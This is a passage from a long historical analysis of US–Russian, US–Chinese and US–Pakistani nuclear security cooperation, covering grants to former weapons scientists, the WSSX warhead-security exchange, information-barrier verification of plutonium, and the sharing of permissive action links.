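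About 40 percent of the programme's work came from a computing centre at Arzamas-16. The centre resulted from a dispute over 16 fast computers that a Western manufacturer had sold to Russia in breach of American export law. Minatom agreed to move the computers out of the weapons laboratory, and in exchange the Americans supported a civilian centre to house them. The programmers worked there part-time and kept their weapons jobs.

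A project at Avangard, a warhead assembly plant in the same city, had a better chance of moving people out of weapons work for good. The Americans helped convert assembly buildings into commercial space, where a Western company planned to make parts for kidney dialysis. In early 2001 the company expected to employ about 150 of the plant's weapons workers full-time. Few other investors were interested in a remote, guarded city in a country with little private capital.

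### Who received the money

By April 2007 the Energy Department claimed that its company partnerships had paid more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs. GAO tested both figures. Its auditors selected 207 projects and found or reconstructed complete payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people.

Of the people paid, 54 percent had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals. Another department rule required people with Soviet-era weapons experience to make up at least 60 percent of each project's staff, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet it. About 15 percent of those paid were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have done much for the Soviet programmes.

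The 54 percent figure is uncertain because the auditors relied on what recipients declared about themselves. Russia refused to supply résumés, and three American laboratory officials said Russian law made it illegal to ask about a participant's past. Some weapons experts may therefore not have declared their experience. Other participants had a reason to exaggerate theirs, because the programme was looking for people with weapons experience.

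The department also lost track of who was on a project after approving it. One team looking for new medicines proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152. A Ukrainian project for straw-fired boilers paid 24 people, only five of whom were among the 18 the department had reviewed.

The job figures were even less reliable, because the department accepted whatever companies and institutes reported. It credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but officials there told the auditors they had employed 160 people, most of them part-time. Kramer cites an earlier count, from late 2001, of eight commercial ventures with 294 permanent jobs.

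These findings come from the company partnerships and should not be applied directly to the Moscow centre, which had its own selection process. But the centre could not independently check a scientist's background either, and relied on his institute to certify it.

### Asking the scientists

None of these audits could show whether a grant made anyone less willing to work for a hostile government. Ball and Gerber (2005) tried to find out in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* by surveying more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38 percent had never applied. Ball thought it was the first study to systematically compare participants in the programmes with other scientists.

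*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 21 percent of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among those without. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

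The gap is large, but it probably overstates what the grants achieved, because donors did not award them at random. Scientists who applied to a Western donor and won may already have had better prospects at home and warmer feelings towards the West. Older scientists and those living around Moscow were also less willing to go to such countries, so if they received more of the grants, age and location would explain part of the gap. The fairest comparison would be between winners and rejected applicants, but the published 25 percent figure covers both rejected applicants and scientists who never applied.

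Ball and Gerber found that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Both groups had won funding, so talent alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Respondents may also have given the answer they thought the donors wanted. The State Department paid for the survey through its science-centre programme, and Ball worked at Livermore, a laboratory that took part in the company partnerships. But one in eight grant recipients admitted an interest in working in one of these countries, even though that answer could have displeased an American sponsor.

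The survey also missed the people who had caused the most alarm, the bomb designers at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, because Minatom would not let the researchers into its institutes. Among those surveyed, scientists with a background in weapons research were as willing to go as the others. That is some reason to think the result also applies to the designers, but they were watched more closely and had once been better paid.

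### Did the grants preserve the weapons institutes?

The main objection is that the United States was helping keep its rival's weapons institutes open and their staff's skills current. Most of the weapons scientists whom the programmes paid still did weapons work for the rest of the year and returned to it full-time when their projects ended. GAO found that the terms of the Moscow centre's grants did not let auditors track what scientists did outside their projects. It also warned that some grants might sustain institutes that would otherwise have had to cut research. Kramer thought this harm might outweigh whatever the centre had achieved.

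Alla Kassianova, a Stanford researcher writing for PONARS Eurasia, says that Moscow supported cooperation between US and Russian laboratories partly to sustain "a uniquely qualified nuclear workforce during hard economic times".

Defenders reply that the aim was to keep the scientists out of Iran, and that a designer who stays in a Russian laboratory meets that aim. Russia already had thousands of warheads, so a little more research there mattered much less than the same skills would have in Tehran. One defender quoted by the Lincoln Daily News (2011) added that Russia and the United States were not on the verge of war. Congress seems to have accepted part of this reasoning. After 1999 it barred the company partnerships from paying people who still worked on chemical or biological weapons, but not people who still worked on nuclear ones.

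The sums were also modest. From 1994 to early 2001, the United States spent a little over $40 million through the Moscow centre on projects involving institutes in the three cities that the Nuclear Cities Initiative later served. The two design laboratories alone employed about 35,000 people, so this came to at most about $160 per employee a year. That could help a laboratory keep staff in a bad year, but it could not keep the laboratory open. By 2000, the Russian government was itself paying nuclear weapons scientists two to three times the average wage.

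The reply works less well for biological weapons, which Russia had no right to possess. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never sent the Moscow centre a proposal, so Americans did not see what the scientists there were doing.

The case for paying weapons scientists is weakest for young recruits. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed for its 2007 audit said the company partnerships helped them attract and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. Managers at Livermore defended paying these scientists by saying that older colleagues pass weapons skills on to them. But a graduate who emigrates instead of joining an institute doesn't learn those skills there, so paying him to join could create the expertise that the programme was supposed to contain.

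Defenders of the Nuclear Cities Initiative cannot use the same reply, because the initiative was supposed to shrink Russia's nuclear weapons complex as well as keep its experts at home. In early 2001 the complex still employed 125,000 to 130,000 people, compared with 150,000 to 160,000 in Soviet times.

### The experts who stayed

*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) credits the Moscow centre with keeping thousands of former weapons scientists at home. The centre certainly paid thousands who stayed, but nobody can say how many of them would otherwise have left, because there is no record of what they would have done without the pay.

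Only about 1 percent of Russia's nuclear and missile specialists took jobs abroad each year, on average, in the 1990s, and most of those who settled abroad went to Israel, Germany or the United States. The share of people at the nuclear weapons facilities who were interested in working abroad fell from 46 percent in 1992 to 9 percent in 1999. The grants began between those two surveys, but Russia's security service was also making it much harder for anyone who knew state secrets to travel. In 1999 nuclear scientists named official restrictions and lack of money as the main obstacles to working abroad. Some of those who stayed may have had a grant and also been unable to get a passport, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two kept them in Russia.

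Kramer knew of no verified case, as of 2002, of a Russian weapons scientist defecting to a hostile state's weapons programme. Bellona (2008), an environmental group, likewise judged the company partnerships by how little know-how anyone had traced from Russia to hostile countries. Finding so little is good evidence against a mass exodus, which intelligence agencies would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against a few defections, because the scientists' new employers would have had good reason to hide them.

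Experts could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) point to foreigners who came to Russia for training. In July 1998 the Russian government cited national security when it closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. Paying Russian weapons scientists to do civilian research did nothing to prevent such training.

The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at Chelyabinsk-70 and was accused of helping Iran's nuclear programme. He denied it and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Even if the allegations were true, a survey or an emigration count would not have revealed one man's work for Iran.

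## Sharing warhead security technology with Russia

Helping Russia protect its warheads was harder than paying a weapons scientist to design a boiler, which revealed nothing about warheads. Some of the security equipment had to sit beside a weapon for years, so Russia had reason to fear that American devices would collect secrets about its arsenal. The United States also had reason to fear that explaining its own security systems would show Russians how to defeat them. The two governments still agreed to exchange this kind of knowledge under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), which ran until 2005.

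### Who wanted the exchange

Russian specialists raised the subject in December 1992, when a delegation visiting Los Alamos to discuss the plutonium store at Mayak asked for a separate talk about dismantling warheads. Paul White of Los Alamos recalls the conversation in Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), which collects the memories of participants from both countries. The Russians said dismantlement was on schedule but some problems might slow it. Radi Il'kaev of Arzamas-16 warned that any cooperation on such a sensitive subject would need careful management.

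Il'kaev's own interest went back to the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. He says it convinced most Russian weapons specialists that they needed technical safeguards as well as rules for staff, and that the Americans were ahead on the technical side. His colleague Olga Vorontsova gives two further reasons. START II, an arms treaty signed in 1993, increased the chance of accidents during warhead transport. Russia also had to consider terrorists with help from an insider, which she calls "absolutely unthinkable in the Soviet Union".

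White took the Russian proposal to Washington, and months passed without an answer. In the meantime, with the State Department's approval, Sandia paid from its own funds for seminars on subjects such as accident-resistant containers and the handling of explosives. By the end of September 1993, the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total. Rodion Voznyuk of Chelyabinsk-70 thinks the seminars mattered because they showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. The formal negotiations then took only three short rounds, and Energy Secretary O'Leary and Minister Mikhailov signed the agreement on 16 December 1994.

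### What the two sides could discuss

The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety and Security* (1994) covered three subjects:

- keeping warheads and their materials safe and secure during dismantlement;
- protecting warheads and their components "through external means";
- judging what published material gave away about warhead design, and recommending what should be published in future.

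On a plain reading, "external means" covers containers, vehicles and alarms but not mechanisms inside the warhead. Both countries had an interest in the third subject, since neither wanted others to learn from its publications how to build a bomb.

A joint steering committee had to approve every programme of exchange. Its members came from the US Energy and Defense Departments, Minatom and the Russian defence ministry. Below it, a coordinating group drafted proposals and could set up working groups. Both bodies decided by consensus, so any one of the four departments could block a project. This veto made the agreement easier for cautious officials to accept, but it also meant that every project needed support from the defence departments of both countries.

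The two sides could exchange only unclassified information, but either could mark what it gave as "sensitive". The recipient then had to limit the number of people who saw it and could not pass it to a third party without consent. These duties continued even if the agreement ended. Vorontsova describes three kinds of information in practice: some that the specialists could never exchange, some that only Americans and Russians could share, and some that anyone could have. The middle category was the useful one because a method of breaking into a storage container, for example, may not be a state secret, but nobody would want to publish it.

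The agreement also barred a country that received technical information from suing the people who had provided it if using it caused damage. Each side was to pay its own costs unless they agreed otherwise in writing. Russia could not afford this in the 1990s, so American contracts paid for much of the Russian work, although Arzamas-16 funded some projects itself. Yuri Barmakov, who ran Sandia's Russian counterpart, the Automation Institute in Moscow, admits that his institute's first motives were curiosity and "materialistic interest".

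Officials still had to decide case by case what could be shared. When Sandia invited Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian weapons designer, to lecture, Mikhailov told him he could explain broad approaches but not details. Chelyabinsk-70 later wanted to work with the Americans on computer models of dismantlement, but the authorities refused. The American side also set limits. After a meeting between Mikhailov and O'Leary, the Russians believed they would get fast modern computers, but the State and Commerce Departments would not allow the transfer.

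Within these limits, specialists could sometimes give valuable help without describing a weapon. In June 2000, American and Russian specialists held their first formal workshop on the safety of dismantling warheads, at Arzamas-16. Scientists from Livermore explained how they used dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, to dissolve high explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians said that the United States "has given us a gift". The solvent works on the explosive whatever the shape of the parts around it, so the Americans could share the method without revealing a warhead's design.

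### TOBOS and the warhead in its container

Guarding a warhead in storage is a different problem, because the guards have to know that it is still there and that nobody has swapped it for a training dummy, the trick that had unnerved Deutch. An electronic monitoring system makes such a swap much harder. Typically, sensors on the container detect when someone opens or moves it, and a transmitter reports this to a computer.

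The Automation Institute and Sandia worked on such a system in the late 1990s, which they called the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS). Andrey Sviridov of the institute told Hecker's roundtable that AMIS monitored the condition of a warhead inside its container, and that they tested it first for storage and road transport.

After the two governments renewed WSSX in 2000, a larger project called TOBOS (a Russian abbreviation for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems") took the system to the Russian military. Engineers tested versions for storage sites, lorries and trains at a defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg. The ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looks after Russia's warheads, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency both took part. As far as Sviridov knows, no other WSSX project actively involved both countries'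 militaries as well as their weapons laboratories.

Sandia had its own monitoring device, the T-1, but Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies designed the system in TOBOS. Russia presumably preferred its own system because a radio device from a foreign weapons laboratory might secretly record the radiation of the warhead beside it, or help the Americans count and locate Russian warheads, which Primakov had feared in 1992. Even if the device did neither, its makers would know its faults, and Russia would be relying on a rival to keep them secret.

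Russia did accept American equipment for other purposes. According to *Russian/US nuclear weapons labs share NDT technologies for emergency response* (1997), nine Russian weapons experts spent nearly three weeks at Los Alamos in 1994 learning to use a mobile X-ray system built for nuclear emergencies. An American team formally handed the system over at Arzamas-16 in December 1995. But Russian staff could keep an X-ray machine locked away until an accident, whereas a monitoring device has to stay with the warhead and keep transmitting.

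The Americans had secrets to protect too. A monitoring system's software shows what the system checks and when. A thief could use its performance data, such as how often it misses an intrusion and in what conditions, to get past it. The Americans therefore had to help Russian engineers build a good system without giving them the software or performance data of the systems that guarded American weapons.

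The laboratories responded by swapping finished devices. Sandia sent a T-1 to the Automation Institute, the institute sent an AMIS to Sandia, and each tested the other's device. Sviridov says the tests proved that both systems worked and did similar jobs. An engineer can disturb a container and see whether the alarm goes off without reading the program that triggers it. But whoever receives a device can take it apart, so the method suits equipment made for the exchange better than equipment already guarding weapons.

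Sandia ran similar trials with Arzamas-16. *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* (1999) describes work on the T-1 and a Russian radio tag, and field tests of remote monitoring between storage magazines and between facilities. The Automation Institute also developed a demonstration hall in Moscow, open to experts from both countries, where American programme managers and Russian decision-makers could watch equipment working without entering a warhead site.

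### Negative guidance

Engineers can also help a rival through "negative guidance": they can warn the rival that an approach will not work, without revealing their own design. Suppose Russian engineers plan to protect containers on trains with a certain kind of sensor, and the Americans know from their own trials that it fails in severe cold. An American engineer can tell them not to rely on it in an unheated railcar. The Russians avoid months of wasted work, but they still don't know which sensor the Americans chose, how its software works or how often it raises a false alarm.

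Some information still leaks. In this example, the Russians can infer that the Americans tried the sensor and do not depend on it in the cold. If the Russians asked about ten sensors and the Americans rejected nine, the Russians could guess which one the Americans use. A partner may also take silence as approval. Advisers therefore have to decide beforehand which questions they will answer.

The recipient worries instead that a rival might warn him away from a good idea. He can often check the warning, because confirming a reported fault is much easier than discovering it. In the example, putting the sensor in a freezer would settle the matter.

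Soviet specialists had faced a related difficulty in the Joint Verification Experiment, where the measuring cables might pick up secrets. Evgeny Avrorin of Chelyabinsk-70 recalls that at first it was hard even to state the concern without giving away what they wanted to hide. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high frequencies, which the measurement did not need. The Soviet side only had to tell the Americans which signals were unacceptable, without explaining why.

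### One question behind an information barrier

Russian guards could use TOBOS to tell whether someone had disturbed a container, but it could not show an American that the container held part of a warhead. The need for such proof had become urgent at Mayak, where the United States wanted evidence that the store it was paying for would hold plutonium from weapons. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2002) explains that the plutonium itself may be classified, so its owner has to prove that it matches a declaration without revealing its secret characteristics.

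Los Alamos showed a possible solution to a Russian delegation on 16 August 2000. The demonstration grew out of the Mayak talks and related negotiations more than out of WSSX, although WSSX took up similar work after its renewal that year. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the laboratory measured a real American pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, and released no classified information. The machine answered six questions:

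| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is plutonium present? | Its characteristic gamma rays stand out clearly from the background |
| Is it weapons-grade? | The ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 is below 0.1 |
| Is there enough of it? | More than 500 grams |
| Is it old? | It dates from before 1 January 1997 |
| Is it metal? | The signs of plutonium oxide are absent |
| Is it symmetrical? | None of eight groups of neutron detectors differs from the average by more than 15 percent |

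The designers chose thresholds that revealed little. For example, the United States had already declassified the fact that every American plutonium pit contains at least 500 grams, so the Russians learned nothing new from a "yes" to the question about mass.

The second question shows how the machine worked. Pu-239 is the isotope that weapons designers want. Pu-240 builds up when plutonium stays longer in a reactor, and it releases stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. A low ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 therefore suggests that someone made the plutonium for weapons. The measurement went through four stages:

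1. A detector beside the closed container recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming out. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, which appear as peaks on a graph called a spectrum.
2. An analyser compared the peaks of the two isotopes and calculated the ratio. It could use peaks that lie close together, because the container absorbs nearly the same share of each.
3. A computer compared the ratio with 0.1 and reduced it to a yes or a no.
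4. A data barrier let only that answer through to the display, where a light showed it to the visitors.

The spectrum and the exact ratio stayed inside the machine. The light would show "yes" whether the true ratio was 0.03, 0.06 or 0.09. The Russians learned which side of the threshold the plutonium was on, but could not work out its composition. They also could not see the rest of the spectrum, which might have revealed other things about the pit.

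MacArthur (2000) explains in *Information Barriers* that such a machine must prevent classified information from getting out, accidentally or deliberately, and give the inspector confidence that the light depends on the measurement. These aims conflict because sealing the machine protects the information but makes it harder for the inspector to trust the light.

The designers protected the secrets with several moderately strong layers of equipment and procedure, so that no single failure would release anything. They also added a "security watchdog", a circuit that shut the system down if anyone tried to breach the barrier. The event was meant to show the Russians that the secrets were safe and to persuade them that an inspector could fully check the machine (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000, *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier*).

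The Russians' confidence in the machine had to come from tests on non-secret plutonium. Los Alamos staff first ran it in an "open" mode, which let visitors see what the barrier normally hid. They measured some plutonium plates with a high share of Pu-240, which should fail the ratio question, and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, which should fail the metal question. They then measured the pit in secure mode. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide from the two test samples, and the staff measured it again in secure mode to show that the answers had not changed. The visitors could then approach the equipment and question its designers.

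A dishonest host could still cheat by building a machine that behaves correctly with test samples but lights up "yes" whenever it receives a hidden signal. MacArthur's remedy was simple modules with no unnecessary functions, so that an inspector could check each one. But the Russians saw an American machine only briefly, in an American laboratory. That showed them how checking might work, but they would have needed much more before relying on the result.

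The six answers also would not prove that an object came from a warhead, because any lump of old, symmetrical, weapons-grade plutonium metal above 500 grams would pass. This would be a serious gap in a treaty that counted dismantled warheads, but it mattered less for the Mayak store, because such plutonium was worth guarding wherever it came from.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (June 2001) specified a simpler version for the Mayak store. But the dispute over monitoring there dragged on, and the barrier never became part of a treaty. Arms treaties have concentrated on long-range missiles and bombers and so have limited warheads only indirectly, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains. White says that the laboratories ran dozens of workshops and projects on monitoring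 dismantlement, but that the governments never put the results to practical use.

Better technology might not have been enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* discusses a 2010–2011 exercise in which Americans and Britons practised monitoring a warhead's dismantlement. Confidence in the process proved easy to disrupt, even between close allies.

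### How good is the evidence?

Sviridov makes the most important practical claim about TOBOS, that the Russian defence ministry introduced some of the technologies at its own facilities after the project ended. If he is right, the exchange improved the security of real warheads without putting an American device beside them. But he worked for the institute that developed the system, and he does not say which technologies the ministry adopted or at how many sites. The public catalogue entries for Sandia's *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads (TOBOS) draft* (2004) and the Automation Institute's *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005) have no abstracts, so they confirm that the work took place but not how well it went.

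Other results are easier to check. Afanasiev's *On International Cooperation in Nuclear Weapons Safety* lists projects from Arzamas-16, where he worked. They include new seals covered by 12 Russian patents and a protective sheet for vehicles and storage facilities that resists bullets, drills and cutting torches. They also include a device for sampling tritium in the environment and a method of repairing pipelines, though these had little to do with guarding warheads. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *WSSX* show equipment that Chelyabinsk-70 used to measure radiation and find explosives in test assemblies. The patents and photographs prove that the equipment existed, but not that it was ever used to protect a weapon.

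The rest of the history depends heavily on what participants remembered between 2012 and 2015, when most of the events were over a decade old. Many of them wanted cooperation to resume, so they had a motive to describe it as a success. But some also criticized it. Roger Hagengruber, who started Sandia's part of the work, says the wider effort with Russia became "bloated and dysfunctional" once the government got too involved. Several Americans blame themselves for loading WSSX with projects that had little to do with safety and security. Greg Mann of Sandia also confirms Sviridov's account that AMIS was joint work and led to TOBOS.

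The Russian accounts disagree about how hard it was to get permission. Lev Ryabev, Mikhailov's deputy, says persuading his government was "not a major problem". Vladimir Rogachev of Arzamas-16 remembers that some agencies balked, and Afanasiev writes that hardly any other official of Ryabev's rank would have taken such a risk. Ryabev had the authority to approve projects, and may have seen less of the resistance than the people who had to work around it.

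It is also hard to separate the results of WSSX from those of the other programmes. German Smirnov, who co-led one of its working groups, credits WSSX with railway cars and emergency equipment that sped up the destruction of surplus weapons, but Nunn–Lugar was supplying the same kinds of equipment. Barmakov says that his institute did not distinguish between the agreements and regarded everything done under them as work with the American laboratories.

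Hecker concludes in *Epilogue* that the laboratories managed the nuclear dangers of the 1990s without compromising either country's secrets. No public evidence contradicts him, and the rules made a large leak less likely. But he was one of the main architects of the cooperation, and an intelligence service that had learned something from the exchange would have had good reason to hide it.

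## Why the United States shared weapon locks with Moscow but not with China or Pakistan

Washington had tried to help Moscow keep control of its warheads three decades before WSSX. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described permissive action links (PALs) in a speech. These were coded locks that the United States had just begun fitting to its own weapons. American officials also described them to the Soviets at meetings in 1962 and 1963. Chinese weapons scientists later asked for the same technology but did not get it. Pakistan did not get it either, although after 2001 American officials worried a great deal about who might get hold of a Pakistani weapon.

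The United States shared weapon locks with Moscow but not with China or Pakistan, which is odd because an unauthorized nuclear explosion could endanger other countries no matter who owned the weapon. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the technology's complexity explains much of the difference.

### A lock simple enough for a speech

An early PAL was a fairly simple lock. The important part was the idea that a soldier who has a nuclear weapon should still need a code from his superiors to use it. An engineer who hears this idea can design his own lock. The Americans therefore gave away little by describing PALs, and the Soviets did not have to trust the Americans because they would build their own locks.

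Later PALs are much more complicated. Designers bury them inside the warhead so that a thief cannot simply cut them out. To help another country build one, American engineers would have to pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and that drawings leave out. They would also be talking about things close to the secrets of warhead design. The giver worries about saying too much, and the recipient worries about sabotage. Ding argues that engineers can manage this only if they already have a long history of contact, so that they know what they can discuss and whom they can believe. His four cases fit the argument:

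| | Little prior contact between engineers | Long prior contact between engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple device | Soviet Union, 1962–63: shared | No case, but the theory predicts sharing |
| Complex device | China, 1990–99, and Pakistan, after 2001: withheld | Russia, from 1994: shared |

The Soviet case is good evidence that two governments can share a simple device without being friendly. It is weaker evidence that sharing works, because although the Soviet Union later had coded locks too, it feared disobedient officers and so had its own reasons to invent them.

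The Russians had more contact with the Americans and knew them better, but they were also asking for something less sensitive. Under WSSX, the two sides worked on monitoring a warhead from the outside, whereas China wanted a lock that works inside one.

### What China asked for and what it got

China's interest in PALs predates Ding's case. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a 1982 visit by Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, where no Westerner had been before. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and asked for help with PALs. Agnew took the request to Washington. By his account, Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. He thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

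The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a poor reason to withhold the locks from China. It forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone and helping countries without them to get them. The ban on helping did not cover China, because the treaty recognizes any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested one in 1964. American secrecy law, which restricts what officials can tell foreigners about warhead design, would have been a better reason.

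By 1994 Hecker was running Los Alamos's work with Russian laboratories and wanted to start something similar with China. In a paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary who had just backed the Russian work on material security, he and his colleagues judged that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the chemical explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off. If this was right, China could have used American advice on weapon safety.

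That October, Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. His hosts were particularly interested in making weapons safer and more secure by design. Hecker recommended starting with basic science, as the laboratories had done in Russia.

The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Most of these officials worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. They had some reason to be careful. During the week Hecker spent in Mianyang, the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without his knowledge. According to later research that he cites, the test was a step towards putting several warheads on one missile.

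The resulting exchange was very different from the Russian one. It had a much smaller budget and sent no money to China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) by Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's part of the work. At its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford study by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999). Counterintelligence staff briefed American travellers before each trip and questioned them afterwards. Delegations moved as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. These rules made leaks less likely but made it harder for the engineers to get to know each other.

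In August 1997, 18 Chinese weapons scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing for a workshop on controlling exports of nuclear technology. One of their representatives concluded that the academy should have a similar role in China, because its staff knew which technologies were critical and "the government has to listen to us".

The largest joint project demonstrated material security at a civilian institute outside Beijing in July 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault, nuclear material and the instruments to measure it, and the Americans supplied sensors, entry controls and accounting software. The laboratories had installed the same kind of basic site protection at the Kurchatov Institute in 1994. The list of approved topics never included PALs.

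China also limited its cooperation. The Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines, which would have helped both countries tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests refused because it feared the data might help others work out the size of its past explosions.

### How the Cox report ended the exchange

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up the select committee that would bring down the exchange. Led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, it was to find out whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets. In October the inquiry widened to include espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a secret report at the end of the year and released a version of more than 900 pages on 25 May 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's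 *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*, the committee accused China of a sustained campaign that had obtained classified information on seven types of American thermonuclear weapon.

Concern about Chinese espionage had some basis. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead carried on American submarines. In April 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah told the director of central intelligence that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of China's weapons programme. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratories' contacts with China, because those contacts might be valuable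 for safety and for control over weapons. Hecker says Congress and the government ignored that advice.

Johnston and colleagues found the case against the exchange itself much weaker. The Cox committee alleged that American secrets had reached China through the laboratory contacts, but gave no evidence. It did not separate what China might have stolen from what its scientists could have read in public sources or worked out for themselves. It also made simple mistakes, such as writing that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types.

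Not all of these critics were neutral. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford study's chapter on the exchange, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, one of the laboratories being criticized. The study also acknowledges that some of the committee's evidence may have stayed secret. But the dates support Di Capua, because the informant came forward in 1995 and the exchange held its first workshops in 1996. The W-88 information must therefore have reached China some other way. The looser visits of the 1980s are harder to rule out, though nobody has publicly traced the leak to them either.

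China broke off the exchange. In February 1999, after the White House released some of the committee's conclusions, Chinese agencies told the American organizers that joint work on verifying the nuclear test ban would have to wait. They later cancelled other activities. American agencies and Congress also strongly discouraged further contact.

In March The New York Times reported a Chinese theft of secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says no one has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

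The Cox report also did lasting harm in China. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. The general in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research first wanted a letter from the US Energy Department saying that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and they never sent the letter. The general insisted on it partly for personal reasons. Many Chinese had believed the report, and the country's bomb designers were hurt that even friends and relatives thought they had relied on stolen work.

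The academy also had little need for what the Americans were offering. Hu said that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on material security and related subjects. He wanted joint research in basic science instead, which Hecker had recommended ten years earlier.

American laboratories did resume work with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a later series of Stanford workshops on nuclear terrorism and North Korea. The workshops stopped when the Covid pandemic began.

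The weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange. The physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting it with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organizations held an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security near Beijing, at a centre that the US and Chinese governments had jointly opened ten years earlier (NTI 2026). NTI says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject.

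### Pakistan and the hidden switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might steal one. The United States provided about $100 million of basic help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. A permissive action link (PAL) would have done more to stop a thief from using a stolen weapon. But Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons in a crisis.

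The United States would have struggled to reassure Pakistan that its locks contained no hidden switch for disabling the weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) determines whether a weapon will work, so it is the obvious place to hide such a switch. Tests alone could not have ruled out a response to a hidden signal, just as they could not for the plutonium-measuring machine at Los Alamos. Pakistani engineers would have had to understand the whole circuit, which the Americans had good reason not to show them.

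Russia had avoided the same difficulty in TOBOS by using equipment it had designed itself. Pakistan might have built its own lock with American advice, but its engineers lacked the Russians' years of contact with Americans. The law was also a bigger obstacle than it had been with China. The Nonproliferation Treaty does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so the ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons applies to helping Pakistan. A lawyer could argue that the ban also covers locks, because they would make Pakistan's bombs more usable.

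### Why a government might refuse to share even a lock

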